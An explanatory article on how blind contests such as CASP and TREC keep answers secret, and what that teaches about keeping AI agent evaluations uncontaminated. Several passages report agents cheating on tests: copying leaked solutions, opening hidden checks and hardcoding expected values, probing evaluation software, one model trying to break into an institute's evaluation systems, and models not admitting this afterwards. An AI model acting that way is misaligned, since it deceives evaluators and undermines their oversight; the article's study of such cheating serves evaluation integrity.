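# Blind test servers and what they teach about keeping AI agent evaluations uncontaminated

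## What a blind test hides, and from whom

In a blind test, entrants cannot learn the correct answers before their submissions become final. Scientists have run blind contests to compare methods since the early 1990s, in fields as different as protein chemistry and document search, and machine-learning researchers adopted them as an ordinary way to rank their systems. Organizers keep the answers secret because people use scores to predict how a system will do on new cases, and an entrant that has seen the answers can score well without being able to do the work. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to an exam on which two students both get 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answers, so nobody can tell them apart from their marks.

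*Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) uses the Common Task Framework, which the statistician David Donoho described in 2017, to explain how machine-learning contests are usually set up. The framework has three parts: public training data, competitors who all attempt the same task, and a referee who scores their work on test data that the competitors cannot see. The referee is usually an outside party. Of 367 contests in 2023 that offered real prize money or belonged to a conference, 317 ran on a third-party platform.

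### The parts of a test

The *test questions* are the tasks, and the *answer key* holds the correct answers. For a programming test, the key contains a reference solution and hidden checks that the finished program must pass. The *entrant* is the person, team or company whose system takes the test. The *submission* is either a list of answers or a program that the organiser runs. This choice affects secrecy, because an entrant who submits answers must have the questions. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens point out that an entrant who submits code knows less about what the test examples look like.

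A *grader* is the program or person that turns a submission into a score. Graders make mistakes, and secrecy does not prevent them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five public tests had scored as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, mostly because the grader had rejected an acceptable result.

An *agent* is an AI model that works in steps with tools such as web search, file access and code execution. Its *test environment* is everything it can reach during a run, including files, programs, network connections and accounts. The *trace* is the record of everything the agent did there, including every search, file read and command. An agent's task is often to change something rather than to give an answer, so a grader may ignore its closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a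 flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, and a grader that checks the database for the reservation.

*Contamination* is any route by which test questions or answers reach the system under test, so that its score overstates its ability. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort the cheating they found into "solution contamination", where a model gets at information that improperly reveals the solution, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the scoring. Angulo and colleagues separate the two by whether a step alters the system's knowledge of the answer or the scorer's treatment of an answer the system has already settled on. An agent that finds a programmer's published repair and copies it has contaminated its own run, while one that switches off a failing check has gamed the grader. A single run can involve both, as when an agent opens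 the hidden checks, notes the values they expect and writes those values into its program. Opening the checks is contamination because they are part of the answer key, and writing in the values games the grader.

### Four settings

The word "blind" leaves most of a test's design unspecified. The organiser still has to decide what to hide, from whom, and until when, and what to send back.

The organiser can hide the questions, the answers, the grading code or the names of the entrants. These may be hidden from the developer who built the system, the agent that takes the test, or the assessor who marks the work. Blind assessors are common in research. Dong and colleagues, for example, had two groups of people label the same 104 runs without seeing each other's labels or the labels AI models had already given. The organiser may keep the information secret until entrants submit, until a contest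 closes, or for as long as anyone uses the test. The organiser may return nothing, a score, or only a place in a ranking.

In summer 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a programme that tests models on datasets their owners have never released. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), data providers contribute a dataset and a task, model providers contribute a model, and NIST runs the tests in an environment closed to both. NIST therefore hides the data from the model's developer, and the road map sets no date for releasing them. A public leaderboard lists each model's name, task, score and margin of uncertainty. At launch, the programme had only three tests and results from one model.

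One choice about what to reveal can undo the protection the others give. If the organiser hides the answers but publishes the questions, any entrant can pay experts to answer them. Even when both are hidden, returning a score after every attempt reveals a little about the answers each time.

A test is blind only if the entrant cannot learn the answers. If the agent can reach the key, the test is not blind even if the agent obeys an instruction not to look, so such an instruction does not count as a setting. Angulo and colleagues leave these instructions out of their list of controls because a certificate of a test's integrity cannot depend on the good conduct of the system under test.

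### Three sources of secrecy

The answers to a blind test can be secret because they are still unpublished, as at CASP, a contest where entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet released. They can also be secret because nobody has judged them yet, as at TREC, a search-engine evaluation where assessors mark documents only after the competing systems have returned them. In other tests, such as those on Kaggle, the largest contest platform, the answers exist in full but the organiser withholds them. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) describe how Kaggle ranks entrants publicly on one hidden set during a contest and settles the final order on another that it uses once.

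These arrangements fail in different ways. An unpublished answer is safe only while the few people who know it keep it secret and nobody else works it out. An unjudged answer cannot leak because it doesn't exist yet, but the organiser must trust judgements made by people who are looking at the submissions. Both need fresh material for the next round once the structure is published or the assessors have finished. A locked key can serve for years at little extra cost, which probably explains much of its popularity in machine learning, but it must stay secret from every entrant for all of that time.

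### What agents change

Contest organisers designed these arrangements for human teams. A team had months to work and could cheat, but organisers could rely on the fact that cheating took effort, usually needed several people to keep quiet, and could ruin the team's reputation. The developer of an AI system still has a reputation to lose, but the organiser must also keep the agent blind, and the agent searches, reads and runs code during the test.

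Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, write the intended division down exactly. Each task in their test is a set of five things,

B = (q, E₀, G, R, V),

where q is the instruction to the agent, E₀ the starting environment, G the final state that the agent should bring about, R the scoring rubric and V the program that checks the result. The agent begins with q and E₀, and the organiser holds back G, R and V. For a contest in which people email in their predictions, a line like that settles the matter. With an agent it states an intention, because E₀ is a working computer with a browser, a terminal and a file system, and whether some path leads from there to V is a fact about that computer. Somebody has to check it.

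No organiser can hide the questions from an agent, since the agent has to answer them. If the model runs on its developer's machines, the organiser has to send the questions to those machines.

Agents do look for such paths. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a secret string inside a simulated system. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI tested for cheating sometimes attempted it, such as by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak them. In one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to what they had done.

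Attempts are much more common than the successes that evaluators have caught. Hamin and Edelman, who searched NIST's older records in late 2025, found that contamination had produced a correct solution in 0.3% of runs on one hacking test and 0.1% on one programming test. They give both figures as lower bounds, and the models tested are now more than a year old. An agent can contaminate a test without meaning to deceive. NIST's *Background* to the same work sets aside what a model understood about the rules, because a score loses its meaning whenever the solution departs from what the evaluator meant to measure.

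### One test, five escape routes

Suppose an institute wants to know how well agents read and calculate from handwritten records, so it writes 100 yes-or-no questions about the shipping register of a nineteenth-century port. A typical question asks whether a certain ship left with less cargo than it brought in. The agent receives scanned pages, a tool for running code, and web search to look up old units of weight. The institute's historians have worked out the answers, and the institute stores them on its server. After each submission, it returns a score out of 100.

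On a 100-question test, agent A would honestly score 70 and agent B would score 80. If 20 answers, spread evenly over easy and hard questions, leak to A and it uses them all, it gets those 20 right and about 70% of the remaining 80, for an expected score of 76. If p is the honest score as a fraction and c is the share of answers that have leaked, the expected score is c + (1 − c)p, and the gain is c(1 − p). The same leak therefore helps a weak system more than a strong one. With 34 leaked answers, A's expected score rises to 80.2, above B's, even though A is no better at reading handwriting.

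The answers can reach A through *training data*. A staff member may have posted the questions and answers alongside a conference talk, and A's developer may have trained on a copy of that page. Taking the page down later does not remove it from the model. Even if the answer key never left the server, a local-history society may have typed up the register years ago, and a model trained on that transcription could name the cargoes without reading the scans. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination, one of five types they identify. A private test set prevents only one of the five, the direct leak of the questions and answers. Two other types also arise in training, when a model has learned of the event that settled a question or has seen so many questions on the same pattern that it can answer without the reasoning. The remaining type, "acquired" contamination, covers everything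 a system picks up during the run. The boundaries between types are hard to apply in practice. Two outside coders used the scheme on 29 documents, and their agreement beyond chance had a median of 0.21, where 1 is perfect.

The second route is the *open web*. A searches for an old unit of weight and lands on a page that reproduces the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades such finds from least to most revealing: a web address containing the test's name, background such as the source used to write the question, and the question together with its answer. The history society's transcription belongs to the middle grade. An agent that finds it avoids reading the handwriting, which is the skill the institute wants to measure, although finding it would be a legitimate part of a test of archival research.

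An agent can find the answer key without network access if the key is in the *test environment*. The institute's staff checked their grader with a file of correct answers and left it in the folder with the scans. A lists the folder's contents and opens the file. Real evaluators have made similar mistakes. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes agents that found a solution string someone had accidentally left in a task's configuration file.

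Returned scores can reveal the answer key even if nobody has seen it. Suppose a developer answers "yes" to all 100 yes/no questions on a test and gets 52 right. The developer then changes the first answer to "no". If the score rises to 53, the right answer is "no", and if it falls to 51, the right answer is "yes". After 99 such changes the developer knows 99 answers, and can work out the last by subtraction because the original score shows that 52 of the answers are "yes". *BAITBENCH* (2026) classes repeated querying of one hidden test set as a leak through the evaluator rather than through the data. Trying many versions of a system and keeping whichever scores best has a weaker effect of the same kind, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

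The last route is through the *developer's own logs*. A's model runs on the developer's servers, so each test run sends all 100 questions and their scans there. The key stays at the institute, but the developer's employees could read the questions, work out the answers and put them into the next model's training. Dong and colleagues call the reuse of evaluation logs in training "process leakage". If the institute grades with a model from the same developer, the key also reaches the developer's servers.

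The institute can investigate some of these routes better than others. Searches and opened files appear in the trace, and a suspicious series of submissions appears on the institute's server. For training data and developers' logs, the developer has the best evidence.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, attempted this sort of inspection on nine test set-ups from a public ranking of agents. For each set-up, they asked whether answers could have reached the agent through training, through retrieval during the run, or through the testing software. They rated a channel closed only if they had complete evidence that it was, and none of the 27 ratings was "closed". Retrieval was open in seven set-ups and partly open in the other two. They confirmed leaks in only four set-ups, all through the testing software. An open channel shows only that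 an agent could have obtained answers, and a poorly documented test could not be rated closed under this rule even if it was secure. The audit also did not consider returned scores or developers' logs as possible channels.

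## Answers that are not yet public: protein structure prediction at CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the *sequence*, from DNA. Finding the shape by laboratory experiment can take years and may still fail, so for half a century people have tried to compute it from the sequence. Around 1990 several groups seemed to be making rapid progress, but their methods did badly in practical use. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) attribute some of the reported successes to "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structures they were predicting.

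CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has held a round every two years since 1994. Its organisers, led by John Moult of the University of Maryland, collect predictions of protein structures that laboratories have not yet published. CASP17, the 2026 round, had 269 registered groups, 74 of them automatic servers (CASP, 2026).

### A round from start to finish

Laboratories supply CASP's questions, which are called *targets*. A team that has solved a protein's structure, or expects to within a few months, submits the protein's sequence. CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* for 2026 ask the team to keep the structure private for at least four weeks after submission. Until the prediction window closes, the team may not post a preprint (a paper made public before peer review), show a picture of the structure on a web page or describe it in a conference abstract. A team can also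 deposit its structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of solved structures, and tick a box that marks it as a CASP target. The PDB then withholds the entry, currently for eight weeks.

The organisers often do not have the answer themselves when they release a question. Laboratories usually hand over 40 to 50% of the structures when they offer the targets, but for CASP16, in 2024, they handed over only about 20%, according to slides by Andriy Kryshtafovych of CASP's Prediction Center at the University of California, Davis. Someone who broke into CASP's computers that May would therefore have found most of the answers missing. The share reached almost 80% by the start of August, and the last structure arrived on 15 September.

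CASP posts new sequences on weekday mornings and sends them to the registered servers, which are programs that return a structure without human help. Under CASP's *Questions and Answers* for 2026, a server usually has 72 hours to respond and an expert group two weeks. CASP's *Registration Instructions* let expert groups use "any combination of human knowledge and machine methods". A group may submit up to five structures for each target. CASP discourages the same people from registering several groups and cancels unapproved extra registrations, because each extra group could submit another five structures.

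Many proteins work as complexes of several chains. The CASP17 organisers released these targets in two stages, first without the *stoichiometry* (the number of copies of each chain) and then with it. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) found that many groups had correctly worked out the stoichiometry for about 70% of the CASP16 complexes, usually from related complexes that were already public.

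When the experimental structure arrives, the Prediction Center scores the predictions by computer. The standard measure, GDT_TS, lays the predicted chain over the real one as closely as possible and checks how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its true position. If P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of these atoms that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then

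GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

A prediction with 40% of its atoms within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å therefore scores 70. Lupas and colleagues treat a score near 20 as largely random and one above 95 as equal to a model built from experimental data.

Independent assessors then interpret the scores, seeing a number in place of each group's name. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) report in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that the CASP7 organisers withheld the names until the assessors had presented their results to one another, so that a group's reputation could not affect its ranking. The rules for the latest round (CASP, 2026) bar assessors from entering the parts of the contest that they judge. Entrants get their results only after the round's prediction season ends, just before the conference, so they cannot use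 early scores to adjust later submissions.

### Leaks and cancelled targets

This arrangement relies on laboratories to withhold structures that they have good reasons to publish early. In CASP16, 56 laboratories supplied targets, and any of them could have spoiled its own target by posting a preprint.

In CASP6 (2004), the organisers cancelled 11 targets because structural information had come out too soon. For CASP7 they cut the expert window to about three weeks, to fit within a four-week hold agreed with the PDB (three weeks, according to Moult and colleagues). *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities at the protein structure prediction center* (Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues, 2007) reports that CASP7 lost only four of its 104 targets to early release. CASP7 was the first round to reach 100 targets, so the 11 cancelled in CASP6 were more than a tenth of that round's total,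 compared with about 4% in CASP7.

The shorter window is probably only part of the explanation. Most CASP7 targets came from structural genomics centres, which solve many protein structures, and the biggest of these centres had agreed a formal release procedure with the PDB. A small laboratory that has spent years on one protein is under more pressure to publish the structure.

Short windows are hard on slow methods, so for the most difficult targets the CASP7 organisers allowed up to six weeks and set two deadlines. They encouraged groups to submit something by a "soft" deadline at three weeks and, if they wished, to send an improved version before the final one. Suppose a group submits on day 20 and again on day 35, and the structure leaks on day 30. The assessors can discard everything that arrived after day 21 and still score the first version, while a group that waited has nothing to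 score. The organisers applied the rule once, to target T0295. (In CASP17, "soft deadline" means an earlier date for checking file formats.)

Later rounds lost targets for various reasons. The table adds figures from *Target highlights in CASP13* (Lepore, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 2019), *Target highlights in CASP14* and Kryshtafovych's slides.

| Round | Targets | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| CASP6 (2004) | fewer than 100 | 11 for early release |
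| CASP7 (2006) | 104 | 4 for early release; 5 for missing or unsuitable structures |
| CASP13 (2018) | 75 | 8 for missing structures or released information |
| CASP14 (2020) | 65 | 8 for structures not solved in time |
| CASP16 (2024) | 103 | 3 for missing structures; 2 for preprints; 2 first-stage targets for a wrong sequence and an accidental disclosure of stoichiometry |

Many of these losses came from failed or late experiments, a risk of setting targets before their structures have been solved. CASP17 also lost targets to publication. The organisers released H1332, an antibody bound to an influenza protein, on 11 May 2026, and CASP (2026) lists it as cancelled a week later because of a preprint. They released M1370 on 4 June and withdrew it the next day because, according to CASP's *Target List* (2026), another group had released a structure. Neither the organisers nor the laboratory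 that offered the target could have prevented that release.

These figures include only leaks that somebody noticed. A preprint is easy to find, but CASP has no way of knowing when a researcher emails coordinates to a colleague who passes them on.

### The suspicion at CASP14

In August 2020 the organisers and assessors of CASP14 met online to discuss the predictions of AlphaFold2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. They knew the entrant only as group 427. Its median GDT_TS turned out to be 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next best groups scored below 60. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow".

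At least one of the laboratories also suspected fraud. Cedric Govaerts, of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, had worked for about ten years on a transporter, a protein that carries molecules across a cell membrane. He gave CASP only its sequence. Less than a month later the organisers sent him the best prediction, which matched each half of his structure to within 0.6 or 0.7 Å. Govaerts recalled in a message to a mailing list for crystallographers that his team was suspicious because they had sent the coordinates over the internet a few times while working with colleagues. The organisers reassured him that group 427 had done as well on other targets.

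That reply is weaker than it sounds, because DeepMind would also have done well on many targets at once if it had found a way into the PDB's withheld entries. The reply does count against a leak from Govaerts's own email, since a cheat would have had to steal from many laboratories separately. He also wrote that AlphaFold2 did less well on the complete protein than on its two halves, which is stronger evidence against copying. Someone with his coordinates would have known how the halves were positioned relative to each other, though a careful cheat could have got this wrong on purpose.

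Andrei Lupas, an assessor from the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology in Tübingen, proposed a better check. To find a structure by X-ray crystallography, researchers shine X-rays through a crystal of the protein and record the pattern of spots that the scattered waves make. The calculation needs both the brightness of each spot and the wave's *phase*, or where its crests fall relative to those of the other waves, but the detector measures only brightness. One solution is *molecular replacement*, which takes approximate phases from a model of the protein and works only if the model is close to the real structure.

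Lupas's team had good spot measurements for a receptor from a microbe called *Archaeoglobus fulgidus*, but for almost a decade they had failed to get the phases. They entered the receptor in CASP14 as target T1100. Nobody had its structure, so AlphaFold2, entered as group 427, could not have copied it. The team used AlphaFold2's predictions to supply the phases and readily solved the structure. Scored against that structure, AlphaFold2's model had a GDT_TS of around 80. The next best groups scored about 55. Their models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be much use for molecular replacement.

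The answer to T1100 could not have leaked, because nobody had yet determined the structure. The organisers therefore did not have to ask whether a laboratory had guarded its files or whether a DeepMind employee was honest. Even someone who stole the diffraction measurements would still have had to work out the structure from them, which Lupas's team had failed to do.

The confirmation is awkward because the entrant's own submission helped to produce the answer key. Crystallographers call this danger model bias, in which phases borrowed from a model pull the resulting picture towards that model. They normally guard against it by leaving a small share of the spots out of the fitting and testing the finished structure on those, which is itself a small blind test. The bias is also limited because the team had measured the spots years before AlphaFold2 made its prediction, and a badly wrong model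 would not have fitted them.

T1100 shows that the program could do what its scores implied, which leaves little reason to suppose that those scores came from cheating, though one protein cannot show that every other CASP14 result was honest. T1100 was not the only such case, since *Target highlights in CASP14* mentions five targets that laboratories solved with the help of CASP models.

Failing this kind of check is weaker evidence than passing it. *Structure and antigenicity of the divergent human astrovirus VA1 capsid spike* describes a laboratory's attempt to solve the structure of a virus protein by molecular replacement. AlphaFold2's model from CASP15 did not work at first. The researchers removed the parts that the program had marked as least certain, about 20% of the amino acids, and the rest produced a convincing solution. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they would have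 concluded that a largely accurate prediction was useless.

### Weekly and delayed versions

Two related projects get unpublished answers without asking laboratories for them. The first, CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation), runs every week. On Saturdays the PDB publishes the sequences of the entries it will release the following Wednesday. CAMEO sends a selection of these to automatic servers and scores their predictions when the structures come out, so developers need not wait two years for a result, as they might with CASP. But CAMEO can only choose from that week's entries, which include many easy proteins, and a laboratory may have described its structure in a preprint long before the PDB releases the entry.

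In CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, entrants predict the functions of many thousands of proteins. After the deadline, the organisers wait for months while researchers run experiments and curators add the findings to public databases. The organisers then score the predictions for the proteins that have gained new entries. Nobody knows at the deadline which proteins those will be, so entrants cannot concentrate on them.

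An agent with a web browser could find some of CAFA's answers before submitting its predictions. Curators work through the literature slowly, so a function that enters the database in March may come from a paper published the year before, and CAFA would still treat it as a new answer. A missing entry is also weak evidence that a protein lacks a function, because perhaps nobody has looked for it yet.

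### An agent at CASP

CASP expert groups can already search the web, read papers and run whatever software they like, so CASP would not need a new rule to let an agent do the same. If nobody has published the structure, or enough information to reconstruct it, before the submission is final, the agent cannot find the answer by searching, and its model cannot have learned it in training. The agent may find related structures or papers on the same family of proteins, but a biologist would use those too.

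At least one entrant may already be testing this. CASP's list of CASP17 servers includes one called MULTICOM_Agent, though we can't tell from the name how it works.

Old rounds do not offer this protection, even when a model gets the same sequences and rules as the original contestants, because the answers are now public. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, mentions that general-purpose AI models beat the best automatic methods of the 1990s in a recent test that recreated the conditions of early CASP contests. Those structures have been in the PDB for decades, and the models have probably trained on large amounts of biological data. Ouyang notes that many people suspect the models memorised the answers.

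The design also needs questions that entrants cannot answer just by examining the material they receive. CASP entrants receive a protein's sequence but no crystal of it, and they have no way to do the experiment within two weeks. The shipping register from the previous section does not meet this requirement. Even if the institute sent out scans of a register that nobody had ever transcribed, before its own historians had read them, so that no answer existed anywhere, anyone who received the scans could pay someone to read them. Forecasting questions suit this design better because their answers depend on events that have not happened.

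Early publication is the most obvious of several remaining risks. CASP's target list describes many proteins by name, such as "Human astrovirus VA1 capsid spike - antibody 7C8 complex", and an agent could search for that phrase every hour until the deadline. It would find a new preprint sooner than most human teams would. But an agent does not need two weeks to respond, and a shorter window reduces the risk of a leak. CASP7 lost 4 of 104 targets to early release with windows of about 21 days. As a crude estimate, if leaks are spread evenly over time, that is a risk of about 0.18% per target per day, so a three-day window would lose roughly one target in 180. CASP17 gave entrants only two days for many of its RNA targets, partly because laboratories can now solve some of those structures quickly.

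An organiser that runs the agent can also read its trace. When a preprint appears halfway through a window, CASP has to assume that any expert group may have seen it. An organiser with complete traces could keep the runs in which the agent never opened the preprint.

An agent could still get a structure that isn't on the web by breaking into the system that holds it. The structure may be stored on a laboratory's computers, in a colleague's email or among the PDB's withheld entries. The AI Security Institute has caught a model trying to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The argument about web access covers only searching and reading. If an agent is willing to break in, only targets like T1100, whose structure nobody has solved, are safe.

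Careless data providers are harder to guard against. In CASP16, one mistake revealed the stoichiometry of a first-stage target, and the organisers had to release five drug-binding targets again because providers had described the molecules wrongly. Such mistakes waste an agent's run even when they reveal nothing.

Close relatives of a target raise a different problem because they are public and every entrant may use them. CASP17 included two complexes of the astrovirus spike with antibodies, although the structure of the spike alone was already in print. An agent could look up the spike and would then have to predict only how the antibody attaches to it. A score for the whole complex would give the agent credit for the part it had looked up, so organisers also score the contacts between the chains. In CASP16, almost all RNA predictions were poor when no related structure was available, which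 shows how much current methods depend on relatives. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for coding agents, which predicted protein structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it.

CASP now looks for targets that are hard to predict even with information about related proteins. In its call for CASP17 targets, it advised laboratories that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, can already model it well. This advice keeps the contest useful, but a set of proteins chosen because one program fails on them will make that program look worse than a rival with different weaknesses. Excluding easy proteins also makes good targets harder to find, and CASP collected only about 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds.

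CASP scores are imprecise when there are few targets. CASP16 had eight complexes of antibodies or similar molecules with their targets, and the most impressive group scored poorly on three of them. Even if the other five count as clear successes, a 95% confidence interval for the group's true success rate runs from about 24% to 91%. AI developers often compare models that differ by a few percentage points, and eight complexes are too few to detect differences that small.

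Predictors can also score well by submitting someone else's work. For T1100, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted the output of tFold, a public server run by Tencent, sometimes with small changes. This broke no secrecy, because tFold had no access to the answer either. An agent could do the same by sending the sequence to a public prediction server and returning the result. Its score would accurately measure the submitted structure but would be very weak evidence of the agent's own understanding of proteins. An organiser who wants to measure that understanding has to restrict the agent's tools, even when the answers are secret.

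The first CASP17 results came out at the end of November 2026, around the conference in Rome. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, say that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. Their information came from the supercomputer centre itself. The team's program runs several prediction methods side by side and picks the best of the resulting structures. The agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench* would have trouble with this last step at CASP, where each group marks one of its five structures as its best, because they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

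If CASP keeps to its usual timetable, it will release its next targets in spring 2028. A developer who finishes an agent this winter would have to wait more than a year for a blind result from CASP, and would probably have replaced the agent's model by then.

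## Answers judged only after submission: search evaluation at TREC

CASP can check predictions against a laboratory's measurements of a protein, but whether a document found by a search engine helps someone with a question is a matter of opinion. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992 to test search engines, asks people for those opinions only after the search engines have returned their results. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, count 73 groups from 23 countries in the 2025 round.

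TREC's organisers chose to judge answers after submission to save work, not to keep the answers secret. In the first such experiments, at Cranfield in England in the 1960s, there were 1,400 documents and 225 requests, and people could judge every document for every request. The collection for TREC-8, the 1999 round, had about 525,000 documents and 50 questions, so a complete answer key would have taken 26 million judgements. Judging a random sample would not have helped, Voorhees (2007) explains in *TREC*, because relevant documents are too rare. NIST's assessors judged about 1,740 documents per question at TREC-8 and found roughly 95 relevant ones. A random sample of the same size would have contained, on average, 0.3 of those 95.

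### From topics to scores

TREC consists of several *tracks*, each with its own task. The organisers of a search track publish a fixed collection of documents and a set of *topics*, written statements of what someone wants to know. Entrants search the collection with their own systems and send NIST a *run*, which is a set of ranked lists of documents, one for each topic. After the deadline, NIST's assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, read documents from the runs and decide which are relevant. NIST then scores the runs. TREC's *Call for Participation* for 2026 scheduled most deadlines between June and August, the scores for about 30 September and the conference for mid-November.

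An intruder who copied NIST's files in May would have found at most a few of the answers. Those might have come from the searches an assessor runs when writing a topic, to estimate how many relevant documents exist. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes this step. The rest of the answer key depended on documents that nobody had yet picked out for judging.

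### Pooling, with an example

NIST picks those documents by *pooling*. For each topic, the procedure is:

1. Select the runs that will contribute, following each entrant's own order of preference.
2. Take the first k documents from each selected run.
3. Merge them and remove duplicates. The result is the *pool*.
4. Have an assessor, who does not know which system returned which document, judge everything in the pool.
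5. Treat every document outside the pool as not relevant.
6. Score all the runs against these judgements.

Suppose a topic asks for newspaper reports of ships that lost cargo in storms, three entrants each send one run, and k is 3. The pool contains six documents, d1 to d6, and the assessor judges d1, d2 and d4 relevant. *Precision* is the share of returned documents that are relevant.

| Run | First | Second | Third | Precision in the top three |
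|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | d1 | d2 | d3 | 2/3 |
| B | d2 | d4 | d1 | 3/3 |
| C | d5 | d2 | d6 | 1/3 |

A year later, someone tests a new system, D, on the same topic. It returns d7, d2 and d1. The article d7 is relevant, but it uses the word "gale" where the others use "storm", and none of the earlier systems found it. Since nobody judged d7, the scoring program counts it as a mistake and gives D a precision of 2/3. D appears no better than A, although a correct score would tie it with B.

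If D had entered the original contest, d7 would have been in the pool and D would have scored 3/3. B would have done worse on a second measure, *recall*, which is the share of all relevant documents that a system finds. Its recall would have fallen from 3/3 to 3/4, because the answer key would have included a fourth relevant document that B missed.

### Testing whether old answers can score new systems

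The problem matters because most users of a TREC collection download the documents, topics and judgements later, to test systems that did not exist when NIST formed the pool. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) point out in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* that an unjudged document can only lower a new system's score. A new method's win over the published results is therefore real, but a method that seems no better than the old ones may actually be better.

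In 1998 the computer scientist Justin Zobel devised a way to estimate the damage, now called the *leave-out-uniques* test. The tester pretends that one entrant never took part, deletes from the key every relevant document that only this entrant contributed, and scores the entrant again. In the example, leaving out B deletes d4, and B's precision falls from 3/3 to 2/3. A and C keep their scores because their unique finds were irrelevant. The average change across all entrants estimates how much a later system might lose. Buckley and colleagues give these figures:

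| Collection | Documents | Share of pool judged relevant | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 news | 528,155 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| AQUAINT news (2005) | 1,033,461 | 17.4% | 3.2% |
| Web pages (2004) | 25,000,000 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| Web pages (2005) | 25,000,000 | 23.0% | 3.9% |

A change of 0.8% is harmless, because swapping one assessor for another can alter scores by as much. However, the test can overlook missing documents when all the entrants use similar methods, because they miss the same ones and leaving out any one entrant changes the scores little.

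NIST paired 50 topics from earlier rounds with the AQUAINT collection, which held about a million new articles. Chris Buckley, of the company Sabir Research, entered a run that used the published answers for the old articles. For each topic, his program picked the 250 words that occurred most often in the relevant old articles and searched for those. On the old articles, these queries scored 0.90 for *mean average precision*, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top. On the new ones they scored 0.266, only slightly above the middle of the field, so the old answers helped little once the documents had changed.

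Yet this middling run contributed 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 pooled runs had supplied. Without them in the key, its score would have been 0.202, a loss of nearly a quarter. Buckley and colleagues traced the gap to the words in the topics' titles. Most systems rank documents containing those words first, and a large collection has enough of them to fill the pool, so assessors never see relevant documents that use other words. On average, a title word appeared in about 72% of AQUAINT's known relevant documents, compared with 59% for the same topics in the older collection. The 2005 web collection probably has a worse form of the same bias, despite its change of only 3.9%, because the track required a search on title words and many entrants relied on them.

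The TREC-8 judgments held up better. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin took three runs from neural search engines, which try to match meaning as well as words, two from a standard word-matching formula, and 52 old runs that NIST had never pooled. Assessors judged every document in the top 50 of each run that had not been judged before. Only 158 of these 3,842 documents were relevant, and 18 topics gained no relevant documents.

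To see whether the additions mattered, the researchers ranked all 134 available runs with the old key and again with the enlarged one. They compared the rankings by Kendall's τ,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. For mean average precision τ was 0.993, which means that only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs changed places.

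The three neural systems were not strong. Their developers had trained them on other data, and two scored below plain word matching. Voorhees and colleagues concede that some "magical" run might still find many unjudged relevant documents. But it would be badly misjudged only if it also ranked those documents above most of the known relevant ones on many topics.

TREC-8 also benefited from entrants who refined their searches by hand, and later collections may lack such entrants. They contributed 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic run had supplied. When Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents and pooled the neural runs and leftover automatic runs instead, they recovered fewer than 100 of them. An agent that reads its first results and then rewrites its query works more like those people than like the automatic systems of 1999, so it should get a fair score on TREC-8. It is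 more likely to lose credit on a collection whose pools included no manual searches.

### How entrants influence the answer key

Entrants have some influence over the answer key because their runs determine which documents the assessors read. Once NIST has fixed k, they cannot displace a rival's document, because the pool takes the first k documents from every selected run. But assessors can read only a limited number of documents, so NIST has to lower k when many entrants submit very different runs. For AQUAINT, it settled on 55 instead of the usual 100.

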